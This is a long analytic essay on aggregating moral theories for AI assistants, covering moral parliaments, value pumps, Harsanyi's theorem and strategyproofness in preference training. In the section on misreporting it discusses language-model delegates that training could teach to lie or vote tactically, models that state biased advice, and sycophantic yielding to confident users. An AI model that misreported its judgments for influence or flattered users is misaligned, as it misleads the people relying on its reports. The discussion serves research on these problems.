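Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC). One of their reasons is that bargaining can give a different answer when an agent settles two choices together instead of separately, which is a problem about sequences of choices. They say that fanaticism is the most plausible ground for resisting their conclusion.

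### A parliament that votes by lottery

Nick Bostrom suggested the moral parliament in 2006 and developed it with Toby Ord. In Newberry and Ord's version, the clinic would have a parliament of 100 delegates, with 40 for the consequentialist theory, 35 for the duty-based theory and 25 for care ethics. The delegates can trade votes, form alliances and propose new options before each votes for one act. Under proportional chances voting, an act's chance of winning equals its share of the votes.

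The lottery is meant to encourage compromise. A party with 51 delegates can ignore the other 49 under majority rule, but under proportional chances voting even ten votes give a 10 per cent chance of an outcome that the other delegates may hate, so every party has a reason to bargain with every other. Delegates are allotted only by credence, so a theory gets no more of them for treating the stakes as enormous. Splitting a theory into versions also makes no difference when the versions agree about the case.

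If the clinic's delegates make no deal, each group votes for its own favourite and the odds are the same as under the random dictator, so the floors in the table apply to the delegates too. In one deal that improves on the floors, 12 consequentialist delegates and all 35 duty-based delegates vote for Press, which makes the vote 72 for Press and 28 for Tell.

Newberry and Ord are uneasy about a real lottery, because an act that almost everybody rejects could win. They therefore suggest that the delegates negotiate and vote in the belief that a lottery will decide, when in fact the act with the most votes wins. In the clinic, Press is then certain to win. The consequentialist delegates gave up 12 votes for a lottery worth about 5 points to them, but they get an outcome worth 3. This may well be a good result for the clinic, but the three groups would no longer all accept it over the lottery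 they expected if talks failed.

Their own example is Kira, who is choosing dinner. The pork pie would be best for her own welfare, followed by linguine with clams and then lentil curry. She gives credence to four views:

| View | Delegates | Pork pie | Linguine with clams | Lentil curry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only human welfare matters | 40 | permitted | forbidden | forbidden |
| Vertebrates' welfare matters too | 30 | forbidden | permitted | forbidden |
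| All animals' welfare matters | 10 | forbidden | forbidden | permitted |
| Never eat pork | 20 | forbidden | permitted | permitted |

My Favourite Theory selects the pork pie. My Favourite Option selects the linguine, which has a 50 per cent chance of being permissible. Newberry and Ord think MEC would probably recommend the curry, because eating either of the other dishes might be seriously wrong. They expect the parliament to choose the curry too, since most delegates have a reason to bargain against pork, the all-animals delegates also have one to bargain against clams, and none object strongly to the curry. They present this as a reasonable assessment rather than a proof.

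Expecting the delegates to agree on curry seems too optimistic if they are deciding only a single dinner. The 40 delegates who hold the human-welfare view rank curry last, and if they refuse to deal, they have a 40 per cent chance of getting pork pie. Agreeing to curry would leave them worse off, even if they care only slightly, and the other delegates have nothing to offer them in return. A trade becomes possible only if the parliament is also deciding something else that these delegates care about more. Newberry and Ord do allow delegates to bargain over several decisions at once.

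With this trick, the winner could even be the dish that most delegates forbid. The 20 delegates who reject only pork have no reason to care whether they vote for linguine or curry, because in a lottery the chance of pork is 40 per cent either way. If they choose curry, the vote is 40 for pork pie, 30 for linguine and 30 for curry, and Kira gets the pork pie. Delegates who knew the real rule would have a strong reason to unite behind one of the other dishes.

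Newberry and Ord also argue that a parliament can find compromises that MEC misses. Suppose one theory scores acts A, B and C at 10, 1 and 5, and another scores them at 1, 10 and 5. MEC never chooses C, whatever the credences and the exchange rate between the theories' scores. But if a lottery weighted by credence settles disagreements, delegates who judge gambles by their expected scores won't all accept C either. With equal credences, a lottery between A and B gives each side an expected score of 5.5, which is better than the 5 from C. With unequal credences, the larger side expects even more from the lottery and refuses C. The parliament therefore chooses C only if delegates dislike gambling or the rules don't settle disagreements by lottery.

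They concede that no real parliament is an accepted model, and that specifying the ideal one may be about as hard as working out the ideal form of government. The parliament can also make a series of choices that every theory ranks below another series, a problem discussed in the next section.

### Delegates made from language models

*Automated Parliaments* (Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler, 2023) proposed building such a parliament out of language models. Its delegates represent deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics, the last of which judges acts by the character they express. Each delegate has three models. A generator writes an answer that fits the delegate's theory. A modifier edits the other delegates' answers to bring them closer to that theory while keeping them acceptable to the rest. An evaluator scores from 0 to 1 how well any answer fits the theory.

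Each answer passes around the parliament until every other delegate has edited it. For example, suppose twenty people are stranded on an island with little food. The deontological answer gives everyone an equal share. The utilitarian modifier changes this to a share based on each person's stated calorie needs, and the virtue-ethics modifier adds that people should not lie about those needs. The design would train the modifiers by reinforcement learning, rewarding edits that fit the modifier's own theory and edits that fit all the theories combined. A modifier gets a bonus when its version has the highest total score, but only if its own evaluator also scores that version above a threshold. The threshold is meant to stop a modifier from abandoning its theory to raise the total score.

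Ouwerx and colleagues say that the delegates would believe a proportional lottery decides the outcome. But the procedure they specify multiplies each evaluator's score by the credence in its theory, adds the products and chooses the answer with the highest total, which is MEC on a scale from 0 to 1. Although they hope to avoid difficult comparisons between theories, this final step depends on those comparisons. If the clinic's evaluators divided the first profile's scores by ten, Press would win with 0.65, just as it won with 6.5.

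The shared scale doesn't guarantee equal influence either. To give the evaluators examples to learn from, Ouwerx and colleagues wrote 40 questions with answers and scored each answer under the three theories. The utilitarian score is below 0.5 for 19 of the 40 answers, but the virtue-ethics score is below 0.5 for only two. Under virtue ethics, an answer that approves of sacrificing one life to save many scores 0.8, and one that rejects sacrificing one to save five still scores 0.6. Evaluators that learned this pattern would rarely give an answer a low virtue-ethics score, so virtue ethics would affect the total less than its credence suggests.

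They tested only the evaluators, using Claude, Bard and ChatGPT. Each model saw the 40 examples in its prompt and then scored 20 new answers under each theory. The total squared differences from the human scores were 2.98, 3.39 and 3.78. When the models had to give a single score for all three theories, the differences were 4.60, 12.23 and 10.6. The differences were on average 57.3 per cent lower with separate scores. But the models in the single-score test saw no examples, so the result doesn't separate the effect of examples from that of scoring each theory on its own. A single score also can't match three different human scores, however good the model's judgment is.

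Scoring finished answers is only a small part of a negotiating delegate's job, which also includes judging gambles. In the second profile, the consequentialist theory ranks Tell above Press and Press above Silent. A delegate that knows only this ranking can't tell whether to accept a lottery with a 28 per cent chance of Tell and a 72 per cent chance of Press over the random dictator, because the lottery makes both the best and the worst act less likely. Even with full scores, a delegate must work out what will happen if the talks fail and recognise a proposal that the others would accept. In a parliament, it must also be able to invent such proposals, since a fixed list of acts may not contain a good compromise.

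Delegates also have to keep their promises. A consequentialist delegate who has agreed to vote for Press would do better, by its own theory, to vote for Tell once the others have voted as agreed. Philosophers can stipulate that delegates keep their promises, and programmers can have the software cast the agreed votes. Newberry and Ord's trick is harder to reproduce. They can stipulate that imaginary delegates don't know the real rule, but they accept that delegates in an actual parliament would see through the deception, at least over time. A language model's training data might include a description of the trick, and if the model worked out that the most popular act always wins, the lottery would no longer give it a reason to bargain with small minorities.

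## When choices come in sequence

An assistant that works for years applies its rule repeatedly, and a rule that seems acceptable for each choice can still produce a bad series of choices. Majority comparison, for example, produces a cycle in the clinic's second profile. Suppose the assistant is about to tell the partner, and each change of plan causes a minute's delay, a slight loss under every theory. The assistant switches to staying silent, because 0.60 of its credence favours that, then to pressing the patient (0.65), and finally back to telling the partner (0.75). It is back at its original plan three minutes late, which is worse under all three theories than never switching.

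Philosophers call such a sequence a value pump. Gustafsson and Torpman argued that one advantage of My Favourite Theory is that it can't be value-pumped unless the favourite theory itself can be. MacAskill and colleagues doubt that value pumps are a serious objection to any rule, because an agent might regulate its own later choices. In *Second Thoughts about My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson (2022) replies that this defence fails if the agent does even a little reasoning backwards from the last choice. But he also abandons My Favourite Theory because of a related problem.

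### Following the favourite, step by step

Gustafsson imagines someone who gives credence 1/2 to each of two theories and is about to learn of a new argument. It is equally likely to support either theory, and it will raise the credence of the one it supports to 1/2 + *e*, where *e* is less than 1/4. In a clinic version, the theories are the consequentialist and duty-based ones, with new scores:

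| Theory | Tell | Press | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Duty-based | 1 | 4 | 5 |

If the argument supports the consequentialist theory, the assistant must choose between Tell and Press. If it supports the duty-based theory, the assistant must choose between Silent and Press. Under My Favourite Theory, the assistant chooses Tell in the first case and Silent in the second. The opposite plan is to press the patient in both cases.

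To compare the plans, suppose first that the consequentialist theory is true. The probability that it is true *and* gets the new support is 1/2 × (1/2 + *e*). Dividing by the credence in the theory, 1/2, gives a probability of 1/2 + *e* that the support goes to the true theory. The expected score of following the favourite is therefore

(1/2 + *e*) × 5 + (1/2 − *e*) × 1 = 3 + 4*e*.

By symmetry, the result is the same if the duty-based theory is true. Following the favourite has an expected score of 3 + 4*e*, or 3.4 if *e* is 0.1. Always pressing scores 4 under both theories, which is higher because *e* is below 1/4. The designers can know before the argument arrives that My Favourite Theory will lead to a lower expected score than always pressing, whichever theory is true.

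This conclusion does not depend on an exchange rate between the theories. Each comparison of 3.4 with 4 uses a single theory's scale, so multiplying every duty-based score by a million would not change the result. The argument is therefore awkward for anyone who adopted My Favourite Theory to avoid exchange rates.

The new argument also determines which acts are available, which may seem suspicious. Gustafsson removes this link in a second case, where chance alone decides which of two choices arises. One choice offers an act that scores 7 under the first theory and 1 under the second, and the other choice offers the reverse. The alternative always scores 6 under both. Following the favourite has an expected score of 5 + 3*e* under each theory, which is below 6 whenever *e* is less than 1/3. In the clinic, the designers could remove the link by making all three acts available every time. My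 Favourite Theory would still select Tell or Silent, with the same expected score of 3 + 4*e*.

Another worry is that the truth of a moral theory doesn't influence which arguments philosophers publish, so perhaps both probabilities should stay at 1/2. Following the favourite then looks worse in the clinic case, with an expected score of 3. But Gustafsson rejects this way of calculating because in other cases it would count against maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC) even with a perfect exchange rate.

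### Other rules without an exchange rate

When two theories disagree about which of two acts is better, a rule that can't compare the theories' scores can decide only by the credences. My Favourite Option and the Borda rule therefore both select the more credible theory's act. Equal-range and variance normalisation do the same if they normalise over only the available acts. Gustafsson concludes that all these rules lead to the same inferior plan.

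Making all three acts available helps only some of the methods. My Favourite Option and the Borda rule still select Tell or Silent, but both normalising methods select Press, because including the third act puts Press near the top of each theory's scale. The normalising methods would still fail whenever the assistant had only two acts to choose from.

A parliament that votes by lottery does slightly better than My Favourite Theory. When *e* is 0.1, the newly supported theory has 60 of the 100 delegates. Any deal over the two acts would leave one side worse off, so the delegates vote for their own favourites, and the larger group's act has a 60 per cent chance of being chosen. The expected score under each theory is 3.64, which is still below 4. All the delegates would have agreed to press the patient whatever happened if they had been asked before the argument arrived, but afterwards 60 of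 them have a reason to back out.

MEC avoids the problem if the exchange rate stays fixed. Suppose one duty-based point is worth *k* consequentialist points, and *e* is still 0.1. When the argument supports the consequentialist theory, MEC selects Tell over Press only if 0.6 × 1 is greater than 0.4 × 3*k*, so *k* must be below 1/2. When it supports the duty-based theory, MEC selects Silent over Press only if 0.6*k* is greater than 0.4 × 3, so *k* must be above 2. No value of *k* meets both conditions. Normalising over the available acts fails because it changes the rate between choices, setting *k* to 1/3 in the choice between Tell and Press and to 3 in the choice between Silent and Press.

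So even an arbitrary exchange rate protects the assistant, as long as nobody changes it between choices. Gustafsson concludes that MEC may still be the best approach, although he thinks its recommendations are partly arbitrary. He leaves open the alternative that rationality requires certainty about morality, but admits that this is little help to people who are uncertain.

### Choosing the plan in advance

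The other rules might avoid the inferior plan if the designers applied them to whole plans at the start. MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, explicitly allow the options under comparison to be plans. Kolker, Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, build a planner that evaluates whole policies under several moral theories. With *e* at 0.1, the clinic has four plans:

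| If the argument supports the consequentialist theory | If it supports the duty-based theory | Expected consequentialist score | Expected duty-based score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell | Silent | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Tell | Press | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| Press | Silent | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| Press | Press | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Neither theory ranks the first plan highest, so My Favourite Theory would not select it at the start. The Borda rule would select the last plan, which gets 2 points, against 1.5 for each of the middle two and 1 for the first. The assistant would then have to carry out the chosen plan even if it stopped looking best, a policy called resolute choice.

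Gustafsson objects that resolute choice requires people to ignore moral evidence that arrives after they have made the plan, and that it gives special authority to one moment without explaining why. Once the argument has supported the consequentialist theory, for example, Silent is no longer available. It seems odd that an act the assistant can't perform still counts against telling the partner.

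The second objection may matter less for AI systems, since designers settle much of a system's behaviour at one time, before deployment. But if they later retrain the system because of better arguments, they will have to decide whether the old plan still binds them.

Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors propose to prevent cyclic choices by normalising once, over every choice an agent could ever face. This would also keep the exchange rate fixed. But it relies on the agent's original beliefs about which choices were likely, and Gustafsson finds it implausible that what someone should do now depends on beliefs they held long ago.

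One can also doubt the dominance principle behind the argument, which forbids following a plan if another available plan has a higher expected score under every theory. Agreement about plans can come from conflicting beliefs. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) imagine a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each of them values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake is red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it is green. Both would rather have the robot give the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green, which has an expected value of 27 for each of them, than take half each. But they can't both be right to be so confident, so their agreement is weak evidence that the bet is a good idea.

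Gustafsson's criticism of the rules holds despite this doubt. In his first case, the two theories also give different probabilities for the new argument, but they would agree that one plan is inferior even without that difference. If both probabilities are 1/2, the inferior plan is worse by a larger margin.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Unanimity about gambles is also the basis of a more general argument for MEC, which comes from a theorem about groups of people in Harsanyi (1955), *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, gives a precise statement of it. With theories in place of people, the conditions are:

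- Each theory's ranking of acts, and of gambles between acts, obeys expected utility theory.
- The combined ranking also obeys expected utility theory.
- If every theory ranks one gamble at least as high as another, so does the combined ranking. If at least one of those theories ranks it strictly higher, so does the combined ranking.

If all three hold, there are positive weights *w*(*t*) such that the combined ranking orders acts and gambles by

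V(*a*) = Σ *w*(*t*) × *t*(*a*),

where *t*(*a*) is the expected score of *a* under theory *t*.

The proof relies mainly on two requirements. By unanimity, two gambles with the same expected scores under every theory must tie, so a gamble's combined value depends only on those scores. In the clinic, for instance, a coin toss between Tell, which scores 5 and 1, and Silent, which scores 1 and 5, must tie with any act that scores 3 under both theories. By expected utility theory, a gamble's combined value is the probability-weighted average of the combined values of its possible results. Only a weighted sum, perhaps with a constant added, can satisfy both requirements.

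The theorem supports the additive form of MEC against several rivals. Peitler and Schlag note in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2024) that Nash's bargaining solution can't come from a ranking that obeys expected utility theory. Riedener shows in *An axiomatic approach to axiological uncertainty* (2020) that My Favourite Theory can't satisfy both unanimity and expected utility theory. Suppose the favourite theory ranks A and B equally and both above C, while another theory ranks B and C equally and A above both. Unanimity then puts A above B and B above C. Expected utility theory requires that a gamble between A and C rank above B if the chance of C is small enough. But the favourite theory ranks every such gamble below B, so My Favourite Theory does too.

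Someone could reject the tie between the coin toss and the act that scores 3 under both theories, because the coin toss could lead to a score of 1. Greaves notes that people who value equality of well-being for its own sake have a principled reason to reject unanimity over gambles. This objection is weaker when applied to theories, because theories can't be treated unfairly. More seriously, Riedener's version of the theorem covers only theories that obey expected utility theory, which may exclude some duty-based theories.

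### Where the weights come from

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Multiplying the consequentialist scores in the clinic's first profile by two, or the duty-based scores by five, changed which act MEC selected, but each version satisfies all of Harsanyi's conditions. A weight combines a credence with an exchange rate, so a weight of 0.40 could mean a credence of 0.40 in a theory whose points count once, or 0.20 in a theory whose points count double. Mononen's *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* describes the same problem for people, whose weights, within expected utility theory, can't be separated from the scale of their utilities.

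Even a complete combined ranking may not determine the weights for a given set of scores. Pivato, in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, gives a condition under which the weights are unique, apart from a common factor. For each theory, there must be two gambles that it ranks differently but every other theory ranks equally. The clinic's first profile fails this condition because three acts are too few to separate its three theories.

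Riedener proposes starting with judgments about which options are better given one's uncertainty, and deriving comparisons between theories from them. To separate credences from exchange rates between theories, he also uses imaginary cases where each theory has a known chance of being true, as if God had picked the true one with a quantum device. Gustafsson objects that many different sets of judgments would satisfy the conditions, and that choosing among them is arbitrary. He also cites the complaint that a theory of moral uncertainty was supposed to provide these judgments. That complaint seems too strong, since designers could use confident judgments about easy cases to find an exchange rate for hard ones, but this doesn't answer the objection that the choice is arbitrary.

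Further conditions can determine the weights. Peitler and Schlag require the rule to treat voters alike and relax one of two restrictions on the information it may use. Relaxing one gives equal range over the available options, while relaxing the other gives equal range over all possible options. The first version fails in Gustafsson's case, and the second needs a settled list of all possible options.

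Some philosophers suggest that all moral theories might measure value on one universal scale. Gustafsson replies that there could then be two versions of utilitarianism, one with every value twice as large as in the other. The usual arguments for utilitarianism don't favour either version, so an arbitrary choice of exchange rate between theories would be replaced by an arbitrary choice of how much credence to give each version.

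### Different forecasts and different time horizons

When people's beliefs differ, fixed weights can't reproduce agreements they would all accept. After seeing a red cake, a robot that gives Alice and Bob equal weight will cut it in half, although both preferred the bet. Critch and Russell prove that if the robot's plan can't be improved for one of them without making it worse for the other, the robot must shift weight towards whoever better predicted what it observes. The calculation is similar to updating credences on evidence. In Gustafsson's case, with *e* at 0.1, each theory starts at 0.5, and the news has a probability of 0.6 under the theory it supports and 0.4 under the other. Multiplying each theory's starting weight by the probability it gave the news, then rescaling so the weights sum to 1, gives 0.6 and 0.4, the same as the updated credences.

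The same calculation has a less attractive result for people. If two groups of patients disagreed about how often partners become infected, the group with the better forecast would also gain influence over decisions about confidentiality. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, suggests trying to agree on the probabilities first.

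Differences in how much people value the future cause trouble even when they agree on the probabilities. Pitis describes an agent that chooses each day between work and play, and adds up the values of its choices. Play is worth 0.5 on the day, but its value halves for each day it lies in the future. Work is worth 0.3 and loses only a tenth of its value per day. Today the agent prefers to play. It values play tomorrow at 0.25 and work tomorrow at 0.27, so it plans to work from then on. But the next day, play is again worth 0.5 and work 0.3, so it plays again, and the same happens every day after that. It expected a total of 3.20 from playing once and then working. By playing forever it gets 1.00, the lowest total of the plans Pitis compares, while working every day would have given it 3.00.

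A clinic assistant that weighed a patient's comfort now against a partner's health in later years could put off a difficult conversation in the same way. Pitis proves that no fixed way of scoring each act in its current situation can prevent this for every combination of time preferences. To keep to its original plan, the agent has to reduce the weight of play relative to work with each passing day, so it has to remember how long ago it made the plan.

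## Who can gain by misreporting

All the rules so far take the rankings and scores as given. But someone has to supply them, and a lie might get that person a better result. In the clinic's second profile, the Borda rule selects Tell, which care ethics ranks last. Suppose a delegate speaks for care ethics and knows how the other theories rank the acts. It can swap its top two acts:

| Ranking the care delegate reports | Tell | Press | Silent |
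|---|---|---|---|
| Press, Silent, Tell (true) | 1.15 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Silent, Press, Tell (false) | 1.15 | 0.65 | 1.20 |

Silent now wins. The delegate prefers Press to Silent, but nothing it could have reported would have made Press win. The consequentialist delegate can't change this result, because it already gives Tell as many points as it can and Silent none.

The lie works only because the delegate knows the other rankings. If the duty-based delegate tried to stop Tell by ranking it last, while the care ethics delegate reported honestly, Press would win with 1.25 points, even though the duty-based theory actually ranks Press last.

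Choosing a different voting rule doesn't solve the problem. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s that every rule which accepts any set of rankings and always picks a single winner has at least one of these features:

- One voter always decides the result.
- At most two options can ever win.
- In some situation, a voter can gain by misreporting.

A rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting. My Favourite Theory is strategyproof when the credences are fixed, because the most credible theory is a dictator, meaning that it alone determines the choice. Majority voting between two acts is also strategyproof, since voting for the act you like less can only help that act win. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that every non-dictatorial, deterministic rule with three or more possible outcomes sometimes lets someone gain by misreporting, but it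 does not show that these opportunities are common or easy to spot.

Gibbard also proved a broader result that covers scores and grades. With scores, a delegate can lie simply by exaggerating. In the first profile, MEC selects Press, but the consequentialist delegate can get Tell by doubling all its scores. A fixed scale from 0 to 10 prevents that, but the duty-based delegate can still score Press at 0 instead of 8. Press then falls from 6.5 to 3.7, and Silent wins with 4.5. Variance normalisation doesn't stop this lie either. Silent wins with 0.99, ahead of Tell at 0.95 and Press at 0.89.

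An and Du point out that rules learned from data have the same weakness. Designers can try to reduce it by searching during training for the most profitable lie and penalising the rule for what the liar would gain. Researchers have used this method most in learned auctions. There, a weak search can miss the best lies, so a mechanism may seem resistant to lying in training but fail against a bidder who searches harder.

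### Who the liar could be

MacAskill wasn't worried about tactical voting under the Borda rule because a moral theory has no interests. But in a working system, the people or programs that produce the rankings may have aims of their own.

Suppose the clinic trains one language model per theory and rewards each model when the final decision scores well under its theory. Training could then teach the models to lie, and the theorem applies to them as it does to human voters. (Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman have trained agents that vote tactically on behalf of theories, which a later section describes.)

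It is less clear what a model would do if its designers only asked it to argue for a theory. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) tested eight language models over 39,569 calls in a standard economics game, where an adviser knows a number and wants the listener to act as if it were somewhat higher. If the adviser always adds the same amount, a listener who knows this can subtract it, so in the game's standard solution the adviser gives only a range that contains the number. Without further guidance, the models instead stated the true number plus their bias, which let the listener work out the number. When the prompt told them how many ranges the solution contains, the reasoning models could work out the exact ranges, and the strongest did so in 84 to 99 per cent of its messages, while the models without reasoning never did. Being vague would not have benefited the models in this test, so it doesn't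 show what they would do when vagueness is to their advantage.

This is only mildly reassuring for the clinic. A listener can subtract a known bias, but MEC adds up whatever scores it receives, so a delegate that openly adds its bias to every score it wants to raise would still change the result.

Designers can control the outcome without anyone lying about a ranking. The theorem doesn't apply here, because it takes the list of voters and options as fixed, and the designers write both lists. Suppose they drop the credences and give each theory one vote. Under the Borda rule, the second profile is then a three-way tie, with 3 points for each act. If they now split one theory into two versions that agree about this case, they can pick the winner:

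| Theory they split | Tell | Press | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Duty-based | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Care ethics | 3 | 5 | 4 |

Dividing a theory's credence between its versions prevents this under the Borda rule and MEC, though not under My Favourite Theory. But the designers also choose the credences, and an outsider can't easily check whether 0.40 is their actual credence.

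Designers can also influence the result by choosing which options to include. Adding Late Silence, a slightly worse copy of Silent, changed the Borda winner from Tell to Silent. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) similarly shows that adding near-copies of some answers to preference training data can substantially change the reward model, even if the preferences of the people comparing the answers stay the same. This can happen by accident, because language models write many of the answers and often repeat themselves.

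Procaccia and colleagues give an answer less weight the more it resembles others in the data, and they prove that this limits the effect of near-copies. They also tested the method on answers to a single prompt, with language models as the judges, and near-copies affected the standard method significantly more than the weighted one. A similar repair failed for the Borda rule, but Procaccia and colleagues assume that people who barely distinguish two answers choose each about half the time, so the original doesn't win nearly every comparison with its near-copy.

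Users don't vote, but they can influence the judgments that the system combines. The clinic's two profiles differ in whether the duty-based theory treats pressing a patient as manipulation. Suppose a patient who wants to keep the secret persuades the assistant that the theory does treat it that way. Under the Borda rule, the result changes from Press to Tell, the outcome the patient wanted least. A patient who understood the rule might choose an argument more likely to keep the secret.

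Models are known to yield to this kind of pressure by agreeing with confident users or overstating their certainty, even when their internal belief hasn't changed. *Resist and Update* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) presents a method that estimates what the model would have reported without the pressure and adjusts the model's internal activity to match. The aim is a model that ignores prestige and insistence but still responds to evidence. The method worked on three families of models and carried over to an existing test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Conversations at the clinic would be a harder test, because the same sentence can be both pressure and evidence. A patient who says that the partner is violent may be trying to win the argument, but if the claim is true, it should affect the assistant's answer.

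### Annotators who want influence

The theorem applies most directly to the people whose comparisons train a model. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies annotators who care how the finished model behaves. Each annotator values an answer by adding up its features, such as warmth or brevity, weighted by how much they matter to that annotator. Training estimates those weights from the annotator's comparisons, and an annotator can lie by comparing answers as though the weights were different.

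In their simplest example, answers have two features, say brevity and warmth. One annotator cares only about brevity and the other only about warmth. Answer A scores 1/2 on both features, and answer B scores 3/4 on brevity and 0 on warmth. If both annotators are honest, A is worth 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 in total and B is worth 3/4, so the model learns to give A. If the first annotator instead pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like brevity, A appears to be worth 0 to them and 1/2 to the other annotator, for a total of 1/2. B's total is still 3/4, so the model learns to give B. The first annotator's true benefit rises from 1/2 to 3/4, while the true total falls from 1 to 3/4.

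Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that under one recent method, a single strategic annotator can make the trained model almost useless to the group by claiming to care intensely about a feature that matters to nobody.

They also prove that a strategyproof method, under which no annotator can gain by misreporting, achieves in the worst case at most 1/*k* of the best possible average welfare with *k* annotators. The proof turns the training problem into an election and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that a strategyproof method must either let one annotator decide or choose between two fixed options. Suppose one of ten annotators decides, and slightly prefers an answer that is useless to the others over one that all ten value highly. The group then gets about a tenth of the welfare it could have had. If the method chooses between two fixed options, both might be nearly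 worthless to everyone.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, find that whether annotators can gain by lying depends on how they choose between answers they value almost equally. Researchers commonly assume that people choose somewhat randomly, so someone who slightly prefers one answer might pick it 60 per cent of the time. By picking it every time, that person would pull the model further in their direction. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, nearly every annotator gains by exaggerating how strong their preferences are in standard training, and that exaggerating more always benefits them more. But if everyone always picks the answer they prefer, the data don't show how strong any preference is, so annotators can't exaggerate. Standard training is then strategyproof, provided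 that people value answers by adding up known features and that the questions in training match those the model will face in use.

Part of this result depends on what counts as a lie. Someone who always clicks on the answer they like slightly better probably doesn't think they are manipulating anything. It is more worrying when a training method estimates how strongly each person feels and then acts on the estimate, as in the brevity example.

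Groups can also lie. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies groups that share one model, such as departments of a company or hospitals in a city. Each group reports its size and a reward model that scores possible answers. The provider maximises the groups' total benefit, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Sun and colleagues prove that a group that sees some value in every answer, but more in some than in others, can always gain by understating the value of the answer it likes least, whatever the other groups report.

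Sun and colleagues also ran an experiment with Llama-2 7B, a small language model from 2023. In one task, one group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted funny ones. In a second task, one group wanted faithful summaries and the other wanted good-quality ones. The group sizes were 3 and 7, 5 and 5, or 7 and 3. One group misreported, either by inflating its size or by shifting its reported scores away from the other group's preferences. Both kinds of misreporting gave that group a model it valued more.

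Sun and colleagues scripted these lies themselves, and the other two papers prove what strategic annotators could achieve. None of the three measures how often real annotators lie to gain influence. That probably depends on who they are. A contractor who labels a few hundred comparisons among many thousands has little to gain and probably doesn't know the rule. A hospital department that will use the finished model every day has much more reason to learn it.

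### What honest rules cost

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers only rules that do not involve chance. Under a random dictatorship, a lottery picks one voter and that voter's favourite option wins. Voters have no reason to misreport their favourite, because a ballot matters only if it is picked, and it then decides the result alone. Gibbard showed in 1977 that, when voters may have any preferences over three or more options, these lotteries are essentially the only strategyproof rules that also respect unanimity.

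If the scores in the clinic's first profile share a unit, weighting each act's total by its chance in the lottery gives an expected total of 0.40 × 4.0 + 0.35 × 4.5 + 0.25 × 6.5 = 4.8. This is about 26 per cent less than the 6.5 total for Press, the best act. Most of the loss occurs because the lottery ignores second choices, and Press is a close second under the duty-based theory.

Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated the same kind of loss from real people's choices in four areas. They estimated each person's preferences from the comparisons that person made, then compared the average welfare a random dictatorship would achieve with that of the best possible model. Zero welfare means doing no better than choosing at random.

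| What people compared | Welfare lost | Average majority margin |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who need a kidney | 15.7% | 0.66 |
| Answers from language models | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| Recipients of donated food | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Victims in Moral Machine dilemmas | 41.8% | 0.41 |

The margin is the average gap between the shares of people on each side of a comparison, so 1 means everyone agrees and 0 means an even split. Ensuring honesty leads to larger losses when people disagree more. The losses are moderate in these data, but Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that there is no limit to how bad a random dictatorship can be. The worst cases arise when a few people feel strongly one way and a large majority leans weakly the other way. The food data come from only 19 people.

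Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a single model whose answers vary from one occasion to the next can replace the lottery, giving everyone the same expected welfare or coming as close to it as the designers like. They also show that standard training already approximates a random dictatorship when annotators are decisive and each has the same chance of labelling any question. Under those conditions, whoever recruits the annotators in effect sets the lottery's odds.

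Median rules need no lottery and give no one a reason to misreport when the options can be placed on a line and everyone prefers outcomes closer to their own favourite. Suppose three groups of patients want the assistant to wait 2, 5 and 20 days before it warns a partner. The average is 9 days, but the group that wants 20 can raise it to 19 by asking for 50. The median stays at 5 days however much that group exaggerates. The group could move the median only by asking for fewer than 5 days, which would make the outcome worse for it. But the median doesn't reflect how far 5 days is from 20, or how much the extra days matter. It also doesn't work for the clinic's second profile, because those rankings don't fit on a line.

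Kleine Buening and colleagues extend the median to answers with many features. For each feature, their method takes the median of the annotators' estimated weights. Because the estimates are uncertain, it chooses the model that does best on the least favourable estimates consistent with the data. The method is only approximately strategyproof, but the limit on what an annotator can gain by lying halves if they label four times as many comparisons. The trained model also approaches the best possible one as the numbers of annotators and comparisons grow. However, one part of the error bound grows with the number of annotators. If that number doubles, each annotator must label about four times as many comparisons to keep that part from growing.

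These guarantees require a model that can adjust each feature independently of the others. This may be roughly possible for warmth and brevity, but not for the features that matter most in the clinic, because the more the assistant tells the partner, the less of the patient's secret it keeps.

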